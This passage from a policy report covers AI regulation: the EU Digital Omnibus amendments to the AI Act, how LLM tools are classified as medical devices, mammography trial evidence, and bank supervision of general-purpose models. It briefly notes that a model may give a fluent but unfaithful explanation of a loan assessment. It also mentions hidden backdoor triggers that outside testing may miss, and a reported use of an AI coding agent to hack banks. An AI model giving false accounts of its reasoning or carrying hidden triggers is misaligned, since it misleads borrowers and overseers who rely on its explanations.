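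A much lower estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system has also circulated. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes this range to the Commission but does not name a Commission document. The range does not match the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, which put compliance at about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Without a document that shows the calculation, the €23,850 to €40,400 range is weak evidence of what firms will pay.

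The figures may also measure different things. Mills applies the lower range to systems whose makers already follow product safety and quality rules, and adds that other firms will pay more because they have no controls to build on. DIGITALEUROPE's figure is for a small company and may include the cost of setting up such controls. If so, the manufacturers who complain of double regulation would pay less extra than a start-up selling CV-sorting software that no product law covers. Duplication would still waste some of the manufacturers' money, but the high estimates would be a poor guide to how much.

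### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 to reduce the burden on companies and deal with delays in preparing for the Act, according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament went further on product law in March 2026, when members voted 569 to 45 for a position that included lighter AI Act duties for products under sector laws, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they could not yet agree on Annex I. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May.

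According to the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, the European Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved it on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, three days after publication. Parliament's *AI Act* press release gives the final vote there as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives an earlier date of adoption, 29 May 2026.

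The Omnibus postponed the start of the main high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The table shows how the amended law treats four examples.

| Example | Route into the Act | Where the AI requirements come from | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | Model chapter | The AI Act | 2 August 2025 |
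| A tool that sorts CVs | Annex III | The AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a medical device that needs outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | The AI Act, checked under device law | 2 August 2028 |
| An AI safety component in a machine that needs outside assessment | Annex I, Section B | Machinery law, once the Commission amends it | By 2 August 2028 |

Many products will remain exempt after the high-risk duties begin. A high-risk system already on the market by then does not have to meet the duties until its maker significantly changes the design. The exemption also covers later copies, so a firm that first sells a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 could keep selling that version for years without meeting the duties. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A product built on a general-purpose model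 may lose the exemption sooner, because developers often replace their models and a new model could count as a significant change.

Critics have attacked the Omnibus from opposite directions. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* calls it deregulation presented as simplification, and objects that lawmakers reopened important safeguards before they applied. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the new dates don't fix the Act's design problems.

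### Machinery moved and medical devices stayed

Machinery is the clearest exception to Raposo's criticism. The Omnibus moved the law on machinery from Section A to Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this law becomes the main source of technical requirements for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission must add the requirements through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council, either of which can block them.

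In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's objection. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake, and whose records don't show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure. Under the original Act, the manufacturer would have had to meet specific requirements on testing, data and logging. They argue that the move replaces known rules with rules nobody has written yet, and leaves workers waiting until August 2028. They blame lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, and point out that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication.

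The postponed duties for medical devices and lifts also begin in August 2028, but they will begin automatically, whereas those for machinery depend on the Commission finishing its work on time. Lawmakers did require the Commission to ensure that the new machinery rules reflect the Act's requirements and give a consistent level of protection. This is a firmer instruction than the one for AI in aircraft, where the Commission only has to take those requirements into account when it writes rules.

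Those instructions have a gap that should concern the unions more than the date. The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that machinery law must reflect, mostly manufacturers' duties such as risk management, human oversight features and incident reporting. The list omits the article on deployers, which requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. That article no longer applies to an AI system that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine, though other employment laws may still require the employer to inform staff. If the forklift's software also scored drivers' performance, it would fall under the AI Act's listed use for managing workers, and the Act would require the employer to inform them.

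Medical devices stayed in Section A, although DIGITALEUROPE's request would have covered them. The Omnibus deletes only machinery from that list, and its preamble names the two medical device regulations as examples of Section A laws. New codes for notified bodies also cover every remaining entry in Section A. In December 2025 the Commission had separately proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a revision of device law, but the Omnibus did not make that change. AI in devices that need outside assessment will therefore have to meet both the AI Act and device law from August 2028.

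Device makers may get some relief before then. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's duties because a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. They could remove duplication, such as two demands for the same document, while leaving the AI Act to cover matters that device law does not address. This method is slower than moving a whole sector because the Commission has to compare the laws one requirement at a time.

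### The missing standards

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure, since no figure could suit both a system that marks exams and a surgical robot. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The Commission requested them from Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a revised one that August. They published their first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, in October 2026. The rest are still in development.

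In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli warns against blaming only the standards bodies. Standards are voluntary, and a company can show that it complies in other ways. But the law does need authorities to enforce it, and she notes that many governments had not finished setting theirs up.

For some manufacturers, though, the missing standards rule out self-assessment. Certain product laws allow a maker to assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the maker must also follow standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The standard from October 2026 does not meet this condition because it covers quality management, which is a separate duty. Unless the other standards arrive in time, these makers will have to pay a notified body to assess their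 products.

Raposo doubts that the standards will work well even once they are written. CEN and CENELEC are writing them to apply across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, and she expects a standard that works in one field to be nearly meaningless in another. If she is right, the problems of applying uniform rules to different fields will appear in the AI Act's technical standards rather than in the law itself. The Omnibus could partly remedy this, because it requires the Commission to request standards that help firms comply with both the AI Act and their product law.

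Raposo also points out that too few notified bodies can assess products under several laws at once. The Omnibus lets existing bodies make a single application and, under certain conditions, check AI requirements while they wait for approval under the Act. They must apply by 28 January 2028, which leaves the authorities about six months to approve them before the duties for medical devices begin.

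## What happens when a general-purpose model is used in medicine?

Medical device law applies to software only if the software counts as a medical device. That depends mostly on the use its maker intends, but American and European officials follow different steps to decide and can reach different answers about the same product.

### How officials decide whether software is a medical device

In the United States, the law defines a device as a product intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or functions of the body. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) reproduces this definition. In 2016 Congress excluded some software from it, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, and some software that helps health professionals make decisions. If no exclusion applies, the FDA places the device in one of three risk classes,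 which largely determine what the maker must show before selling it. The agency can also announce that it won't enforce the rules for certain devices, a policy called enforcement discretion.

For language models, the exclusion for decision support matters most. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that software must meet four conditions to qualify:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors, such as a heart tracing.
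- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, not a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, it does more than store, send or search for data, and it does so for the benefit of individual patients. Device software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so a notified body must examine it. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The EU has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software whose reasoning a doctor can check.

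### A mammogram reader, a doctor's assistant and a public chatbot

Software that reads mammograms is a medical device in both the United States and Europe. It analyses a medical image, so it fails the first American condition, and its only purpose is to help find cancer.

An assistant built on a general-purpose model is harder to classify. Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and test results, and the assistant lists possible diagnoses. In the EU, the assistant is a medical device. In the United States, it may be excluded from that category if the doctor can check its reasoning. The FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how the software was developed and validated and what data was used. A company that builds on another company's model may not know enough to write that explanation. Since the FDA accepts other approaches, the company could instead have the assistant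 cite clinical guidelines, which would let the doctor check the recommendation without understanding the model. But checking takes time, so the FDA does not extend the exclusion to software for urgent decisions. It is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of a list. It still considers such software a device, but it does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not seek public comment first, which they consider unusual for a revision of this size.

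| Outside the rules, or not enforced | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce those findings |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for back pain after an injury |
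| Ranks glaucoma treatments for a doctor to consider | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |

The maker of a task-specific product can keep it in the left-hand column by leaving out a feature. A general-purpose model can attempt everything in both columns, so a doctor might cross the boundary by pasting in a scan or adding the words "since the accident". The assistant's maker would have to block such requests or accept that the assistant is a device. The single-recommendation policy is also difficult to apply, because the FDA gives examples of cases with only one appropriate option but no general test for recognising them. In practice, the judgement about whether alternatives were worth mentioning would often be left to the model.

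The question of intent is sharpest for public chatbots, which developers offer for general use but people also consult about their health. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), wrote that a language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developers direct it only at general purposes and make no medical claims. The MHRA said a model probably is a device if someone has adapted it for medical purposes or its developer claims it can be used for them.

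In the United States, the maker of a health chatbot for patients cannot use the exclusion for decision support software, but might try the FDA's general wellness policy. Under that policy, the maker may claim that an app encourages sleep and a balanced diet, which may help people live well with type 2 diabetes, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes two kinds of wellness software. Congress excluded software that is only about healthy living from the definition of a medical device, while the FDA uses enforcement discretion for software that links lifestyle to a chronic disease. A product meant to tell users which disease explains their symptoms would fit neither category.

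In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives advice based on a user's medical records. The company said it was meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. Martin (2026), a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that its intended use nevertheless includes diagnosing people from their symptoms, and that the FDA should act against it as an unregulated device. The FDA can infer intended use from a product's design, so drawing on medical records is some evidence for this view, though a user could also want that feature only to prepare for an appointment. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reported that OpenAI was withholding the product from Britain and the EU until it had dealt with additional compliance requirements.

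### What a trial can show when the task is fixed

Once officials have classified an AI system that reads mammograms as a device, they can ask for evidence that it finds cancer. The strongest evidence so far comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with high scores.

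The researchers then followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear result and the next screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the numbers behind the percentages.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% (338 of 420) | 73.8% (262 of 355) |
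| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher in the AI group before calling the method inferior. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer reported the 12% as a reduction.

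Radiologists working with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers initially. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the AI probably also brought some diagnoses forward, and it may have found tumours that would never have caused harm. Later rounds of screening should help distinguish between these explanations. An interim analysis found that the method cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, a substantial benefit even if the number of missed cancers did not change.

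The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were fairly experienced. Regulators rarely require a study this large before a product goes on sale, but they could, because the maker, the radiologists and the officials all agree on what the system is for and what counts as a mistake.

### Why no trial covers a general-purpose model

The Swedish researchers knew beforehand which patients they would study, which images the system would receive and which outcome they would count. Nobody can specify all of this in advance for a model that answers any medical question in any wording. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA as accepting that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test in the traditional way. A model may also be replaced before the results of its trial are published.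 Almost five years passed between the first woman joining the Swedish trial and the publication of its full results, but Anthropic replaced its leading public model within five months in 2026.

Researchers can still test particular uses, and their results depend on who uses the model. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a study in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and said what might be wrong and where they would seek care. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used their usual sources. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. Some had left out important details, and others missed a correct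 suggestion among several wrong ones.

A study of clinicians had a more encouraging result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), which OpenAI helped carry out, examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the tool. The study did not show a significant difference in how patients fared.

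Both studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and Bean's participants were only acting out cases. Newer models may ask better questions. But the difference between 94.9% and 34.5% arose in the conversation between person and model, so a test of the model alone would miss it. This supports the FDA's insistence on evaluating the finished device and suggests that evidence from doctors' use of a model may not apply to patients who use it at home.

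Under the approach in the FDA's discussion paper of August 2026, a maker would first test its device on benchmarks and then confirm in clinical use that it performs as intended. The amount of evidence could depend on how far the software acts by itself, from offering information to carrying out a treatment decision, and on how much harm a wrong output could do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The agency did not say how much evidence each level of risk would require, or which health software is a device.

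None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The law firm Covington points to a slow precedent, in which the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but did not issue the main guidance until years later. The FDA had received more than 500 comments on the generative AI paper by the autumn, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by autonomy and consequences, but opposes regulating software that falls outside the statutory definition of a device. Groups representing healthcare organisations asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and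 performance because those companies are best placed to evaluate their tools, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026).

### What happens when the underlying model changes

A maker that significantly changes an authorised device normally needs the regulator's permission again, which would slow improvements to software. American law offers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one and deal with the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another application. Covington notes that plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, one of the FDA's priorities for 2026 is to finish its guidance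 on plans for medical devices.

The method suits software that reads mammograms well. Its maker could plan to retrain the software on images from a new scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it finds at least as many cancers in a fixed set of test images. A company that rents a general-purpose model from a developer cannot make that promise if the developer may replace the model without asking. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* also lists ways a device can change while its model stays the same, including new prompts, safeguards and methods of retrieving documents.

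The FDA asked what contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to such changes. A maker might pay for access to a fixed version of the model, or run its own copy of one with published weights. It would then know what it was selling, but it would miss later improvements, and a developer may eventually withdraw an old version. The maker would still need to monitor its product. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* reports that monitoring could include checking the underlying model for declining performance and invented content.

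The FDA has suggested a confidential file on a general-purpose model, which might help here. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, so the developer would not have to reveal its secrets to every customer. If many makers referred to one file, the FDA could also see which devices shared a model and might share its flaws. But the scheme would be voluntary, and a developer that earns little from medicine would have little reason to keep the file up to date.

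Britain has been testing a similar approach through the MHRA's AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and officials try out new rules on real products. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes one exercise in designing updates in advance for a tool based on a language model.

### Britain's plan for provisional approval

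In September 2026 a commission set up by the MHRA proposed a larger change. Hospitals would first use a new AI product under close supervision and tight limits, and the maker would receive fuller authorisation after showing that the product worked safely. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this approach to the L-plates that learner drivers display. Monitoring would continue for as long as the product was in use, and the public would be able to search for safety information about particular devices, including adverse incidents.

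This would suit products built on language models, whose faults may appear only once they are in use. But it would also expose some patients to a product before the regulator had full evidence about it. The safeguards would depend on hospitals having staff who can notice problems, so the commission wants these early trials to take place in healthcare organisations that can show they are ready.

The commission also found that many makers declare their own software to be class I, the lowest class, so officials know little about its risks, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It recommended a clearer definition of a medical device, a better way of classifying software, and fines for makers that break the rules. In its earlier call for evidence, 73% of respondents disagreed that the existing framework was sufficient to ensure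 safety and performance. Those people chose to respond, so the figure does not measure general opinion. The government has promised a formal response to the recommendations.

Some common products are outside medical device law in Britain for now. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology enabled products* deals with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write it up, increasingly with a general-purpose model. HTN reports that the MHRA does not regulate scribes intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. This keeps a useful tool cheap, but it makes the clinician the main safeguard against invented content.

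### When a developer disclaims any medical purpose

Medical regulators have advantages over a general AI authority. They employ people who know why a screening trial should count interval cancers, not just check whether the software agrees with radiologists. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries to them, so they can notice patterns that no single hospital would see. They can also demand clinical evidence and remove a dangerous product from sale. After the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Act and device law both still apply to AI in medical devices. But neither American nor European device law gives officials these powers over a chatbot that does not qualify as a medical device.

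Suppose two companies offer to tell people whether their chest pain needs an ambulance. One sells an app made for this, so it has to collect evidence, satisfy a regulator and report serious incidents. The other runs a general chatbot that answers the same question and advises the user to see a doctor. If officials accept that the chatbot has no medical purpose, its developer avoids all those requirements, and the company that made a specific, testable claim faces stricter rules. A developer with a separate health service could also respond to regulation by closing it and letting people ask the ordinary chatbot.

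The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* recognises that a language model's output does not always match what its developer intended, especially without suitable safeguards. Martin would require health chatbots to be designed to restrict what they tell users. A strict version of this rule could stop a chatbot from explaining a test result to someone who has waited a week to hear from a doctor. Classifying every general chatbot as a medical device would be even more drastic, since developers would have to prove the safety of medical uses they had never planned.

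Incident reporting would be an easier place to start, because officials could require it without first deciding what a chatbot is for. The EU already requires incident reports for systemic-risk models, and these could cover serious harm to someone's health, but the AI Office would need medical regulators' help to judge whether a chatbot's advice had caused the harm. The developer would also have to learn of the harm first, and a person who stays home with chest pain because of a chatbot's answer may never tell the company.

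## How do financial regulators supervise general-purpose models?

Bank supervisors mostly examine banks rather than individual products, which are the focus of medical regulators. A lender can usually start using a new tool without an official's permission, though its supervisor may later ask how it knows that the tool works. If a bank uses a chatbot to assess borrowers, the bank is responsible for the results, even if the chatbot's developer never meant it for lending. This avoids much of the trouble that intended purpose causes in medical regulation.

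### How banks control their models

Banks have long used statistical models to score borrowers, estimate losses and spot money laundering. A faulty model can cause large losses before anyone notices, so banks follow a routine called model-risk management. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out this routine in guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2.

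The routine starts with an inventory of the models that a bank uses or is developing. A model's builders document its purpose and test it. Reviewers then normally validate the model before the bank first uses it. They check that the design makes sense and compare the model's outputs with real events, such as whether borrowers it rated as safe repaid their loans. The reviewers need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Regulators call this kind of review "effective challenge".

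A bank keeps monitoring a model after launch, because one built when interest rates were low may fail when they rise. The bank can also limit what staff do with a model. If it validated a model for car loans, it should do more analysis before anyone uses it for mortgages. How much work each step takes depends on how much money is at stake and what the bank uses the model for.

The 2026 guidance is less strict than many of the rules described so far. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if a bank's poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

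### Why generative AI fell outside the new guidance

SR 26-2 covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks therefore received new guidance on models such as credit scorecards, but not on general-purpose models.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that the footnote does not exempt these tools from supervision, because banks' general duties to manage risk still apply. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that the guidance leaves bankers to work out the details themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised a request for public information on generative AI "in the near future". It also withdrew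 the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, without waiting for new guidance. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

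The OCC issued its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), on 4 November. It deals with the AI that banks already use, and its title follows a recent executive order that adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and it covers credit decisions. Examiners are to consider the consequences of a failure and how far the system acts by itself, rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can send payments may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

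This is almost purely use-level supervision. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements. Most of the advice concerns what a bank "may" do, such as recording which data a system can reach and when a person must review its work. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

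### A loan decision assisted by a general-purpose model

Suppose a large American bank rents a general-purpose model to help it assess loan applications from self-employed people. The model reads an applicant's tax returns and bank statements, works out her average income and writes a short assessment of her business. A conventional scorecard then calculates a score from the income figure and her credit history, and a loan officer decides whether to approve the loan.

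The bank is responsible for checking all of this. SR 26-2 covers the scorecard but not the general-purpose model. However, anyone validating the scorecard should examine the quality of its inputs, one of which now comes from the general-purpose model. If the bank dropped the scorecard and asked the model for a recommendation in words, SR 26-2 might not apply, even though that would be riskier. The OCC's November framework at least gives examiners questions to ask about such an arrangement.

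A bank can validate the income figure fairly easily by taking a thousand old applications in which staff had already verified the income, running each through the model several times, and counting the errors. The written assessment is harder to validate because a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and it never learns whether the people it rejected would have done so. Old applications can also make a model trained on recent text look more accurate than it is. For example, the model may rate a restaurant's 2019 application as risky only because its training data describes the pandemic that followed.

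If the bank rejects the applicant, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rules under it require the bank to give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The bank normally has 30 days from receiving her completed application to do this. The reasons must be the ones that actually counted, and telling her that her score was too low is not enough. A scorecard makes it manageable to identify these reasons. If she needed 620 points and got 580, and she lost 50 points for late payments, the bank can name late payments as a main reason and show the arithmetic.

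The general-purpose model provides no such arithmetic. If asked to explain an unfavourable assessment of her business, it can produce a fluent reason that had little to do with how it reached that assessment. If the loan officer relied on the assessment, the bank might unknowingly send her a false explanation. The safest design is probably to have the model extract facts from documents and leave the judgement to the scorecard and the officer.

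Many banks seem similarly cautious. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, found that banks were slower to adopt AI for core financial decisions than for operations, partly because of concerns about explaining the results. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) suggests that firms choose more explainable AI where they can, or add other controls where they cannot.

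### What the bank cannot see

Banks bought models from suppliers long before language models existed, and the agencies accept that a supplier may keep its code, data and methods secret. They still expect the bank to understand the model's design and performance and to check that it stays accurate. A bank might be able to do this with a supplier that sells only credit scores, but a bank that rents a general-purpose model may know as little about its training as a device maker does.

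The bank can still learn a good deal by testing the model from outside. For example, it can change only the applicant's name or address and see whether the assessment changes. But it cannot search the training data for the source of a bias, and it is unlikely to find a hidden trigger of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan described. The test results may also stop being valid when the developer updates the model. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC framework allows banks to adapt the scope and frequency of their checks to models that a third party keeps changing, but this helps only if the bank learns of the change.

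### The same loan under EU law

The AI Act lists systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, including the self-employed, as high-risk, but not systems that assess companies or detect fraud. A bank that builds its own lending system is both provider and deployer, and has the duties of both. It could claim the exemption for narrow clerical tasks if the system only copied income figures from documents, but probably not if it also wrote an assessment of the borrower.

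These duties come on top of banking law, which already requires lenders to govern their models and assess borrowers properly. To limit duplication, the Act lets a bank use its existing internal controls to satisfy most of the requirement for a quality management system and the deployer's duty to monitor, and lets it keep the records the Act requires with its other files. The national authority that supervises the bank will normally enforce the Act too.

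In November 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks, published a comparison of duties under the AI Act and banking law. It found no significant contradictions, described the Act as complementary, and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, but it expected banks to need some effort to combine the two sets of duties.

That is good news for banks, but consistent laws can still create extra work. The two laws also protect different people. Banking supervisors worry mainly about loans that borrowers will not repay. If a model wrongly rejects good borrowers from a small minority, the bank may lose so little profit that its risk managers never look into it. The AI Act gives someone a reason to look, because it sets requirements on biased data and requires lenders to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. In the United States, the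 law against discrimination in lending mostly serves that purpose.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Checking the scorecard** | SR 26-2, which is not enforceable in itself | Banking law, plus the AI Act from December 2027 |
| **Checking the general-purpose model's assessment** | General duties to manage risk, with the OCC framework as a guide for examiners | The same laws as for the scorecard |
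| **Explaining a rejection** | The specific main reasons | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision, with further rights if the assessment was automated |
| **Duties on the model's developer** | None in the banking guidance | The AI Act's model chapter, enforced by the AI Office |

Several EU laws give people further rights. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, that a person can demand an intelligible account of how an automated assessment used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. A revised consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets borrowers ask for a human to review an automated assessment. EU lenders therefore have even more reason not to use a language model's output in credit decisions.

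### Many banks relying on a few models

The financial system could be in danger even if each bank validated its model perfectly. Suppose forty banks rent the same model, and an update makes it rate small builders as slightly riskier. Each bank sees loan approvals fall by an amount within its normal range, but small builders face stricter lending from all forty banks in the same week.

SR 26-2 asks banks to consider "aggregate risk", including the danger that several models share the same assumptions or data. But a bank can do this only for its own models, because it does not know what its competitors use. It can arrange a second supplier in case the first one fails, but it cannot tell whether that supplier would cope if many banks switched to it at once. Anthropic's suspension of Fable and Mythos under export controls shows that models can suddenly become unavailable without a technical fault.

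In November 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of British financial firms' use of AI. The three outside suppliers of AI models that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions. The survey covered every kind of AI and did not weight mentions by the importance of each use, so it is only a rough guide to dependence on general-purpose models. In October 2025 the chair of the Financial Stability Board warned that AI was increasing financial firms' dependence on third parties.

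### Rules for critical suppliers

The EU and Britain have both given financial regulators some power over suppliers whose failure could hurt many firms at once. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and European authorities use these to identify critical suppliers. An overseer can then demand documents from a supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. It can fine an uncooperative supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. The overseer cannot force a supplier to follow its recommendations, but as a last resort national authorities can make banks stop using the service.

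The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business was developing general-purpose models. Banks often use such models through those cloud services, so the overseers may see the computers that run a model but not how its developer trained it.

British rules for "critical third parties" also took effect in January 2025. They let the Bank of England and the financial regulators set standards for a supplier, gather information from it and give it directions, but only once the Treasury has designated it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated anyone, and urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

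American regulators have an older power, under the Bank Service Company Act, to examine firms that perform certain services for banks. It fits a company that processes a bank's payments, but it is much less clear how far it would let regulators examine a model developer's training and safety tests.

### Models that can break into banks

Since mid-2026, central banks have worried at least as much about criminals' use of AI as about banks' own use. In May the OCC warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and easier to carry out, though it also helped banks defend themselves, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026). On 31 August Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Bailey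 asked firms to prepare for attacks that disrupt several institutions, or the technology they share, at the same time.

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pushing banks for better recovery plans. It also reports that three American regulators have been questioning banks about their use of advanced models, including whether they use Chinese technology and whether they can control autonomous systems. The article relies on unnamed sources, but the threat to banks has also been described publicly. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used a Chinese AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

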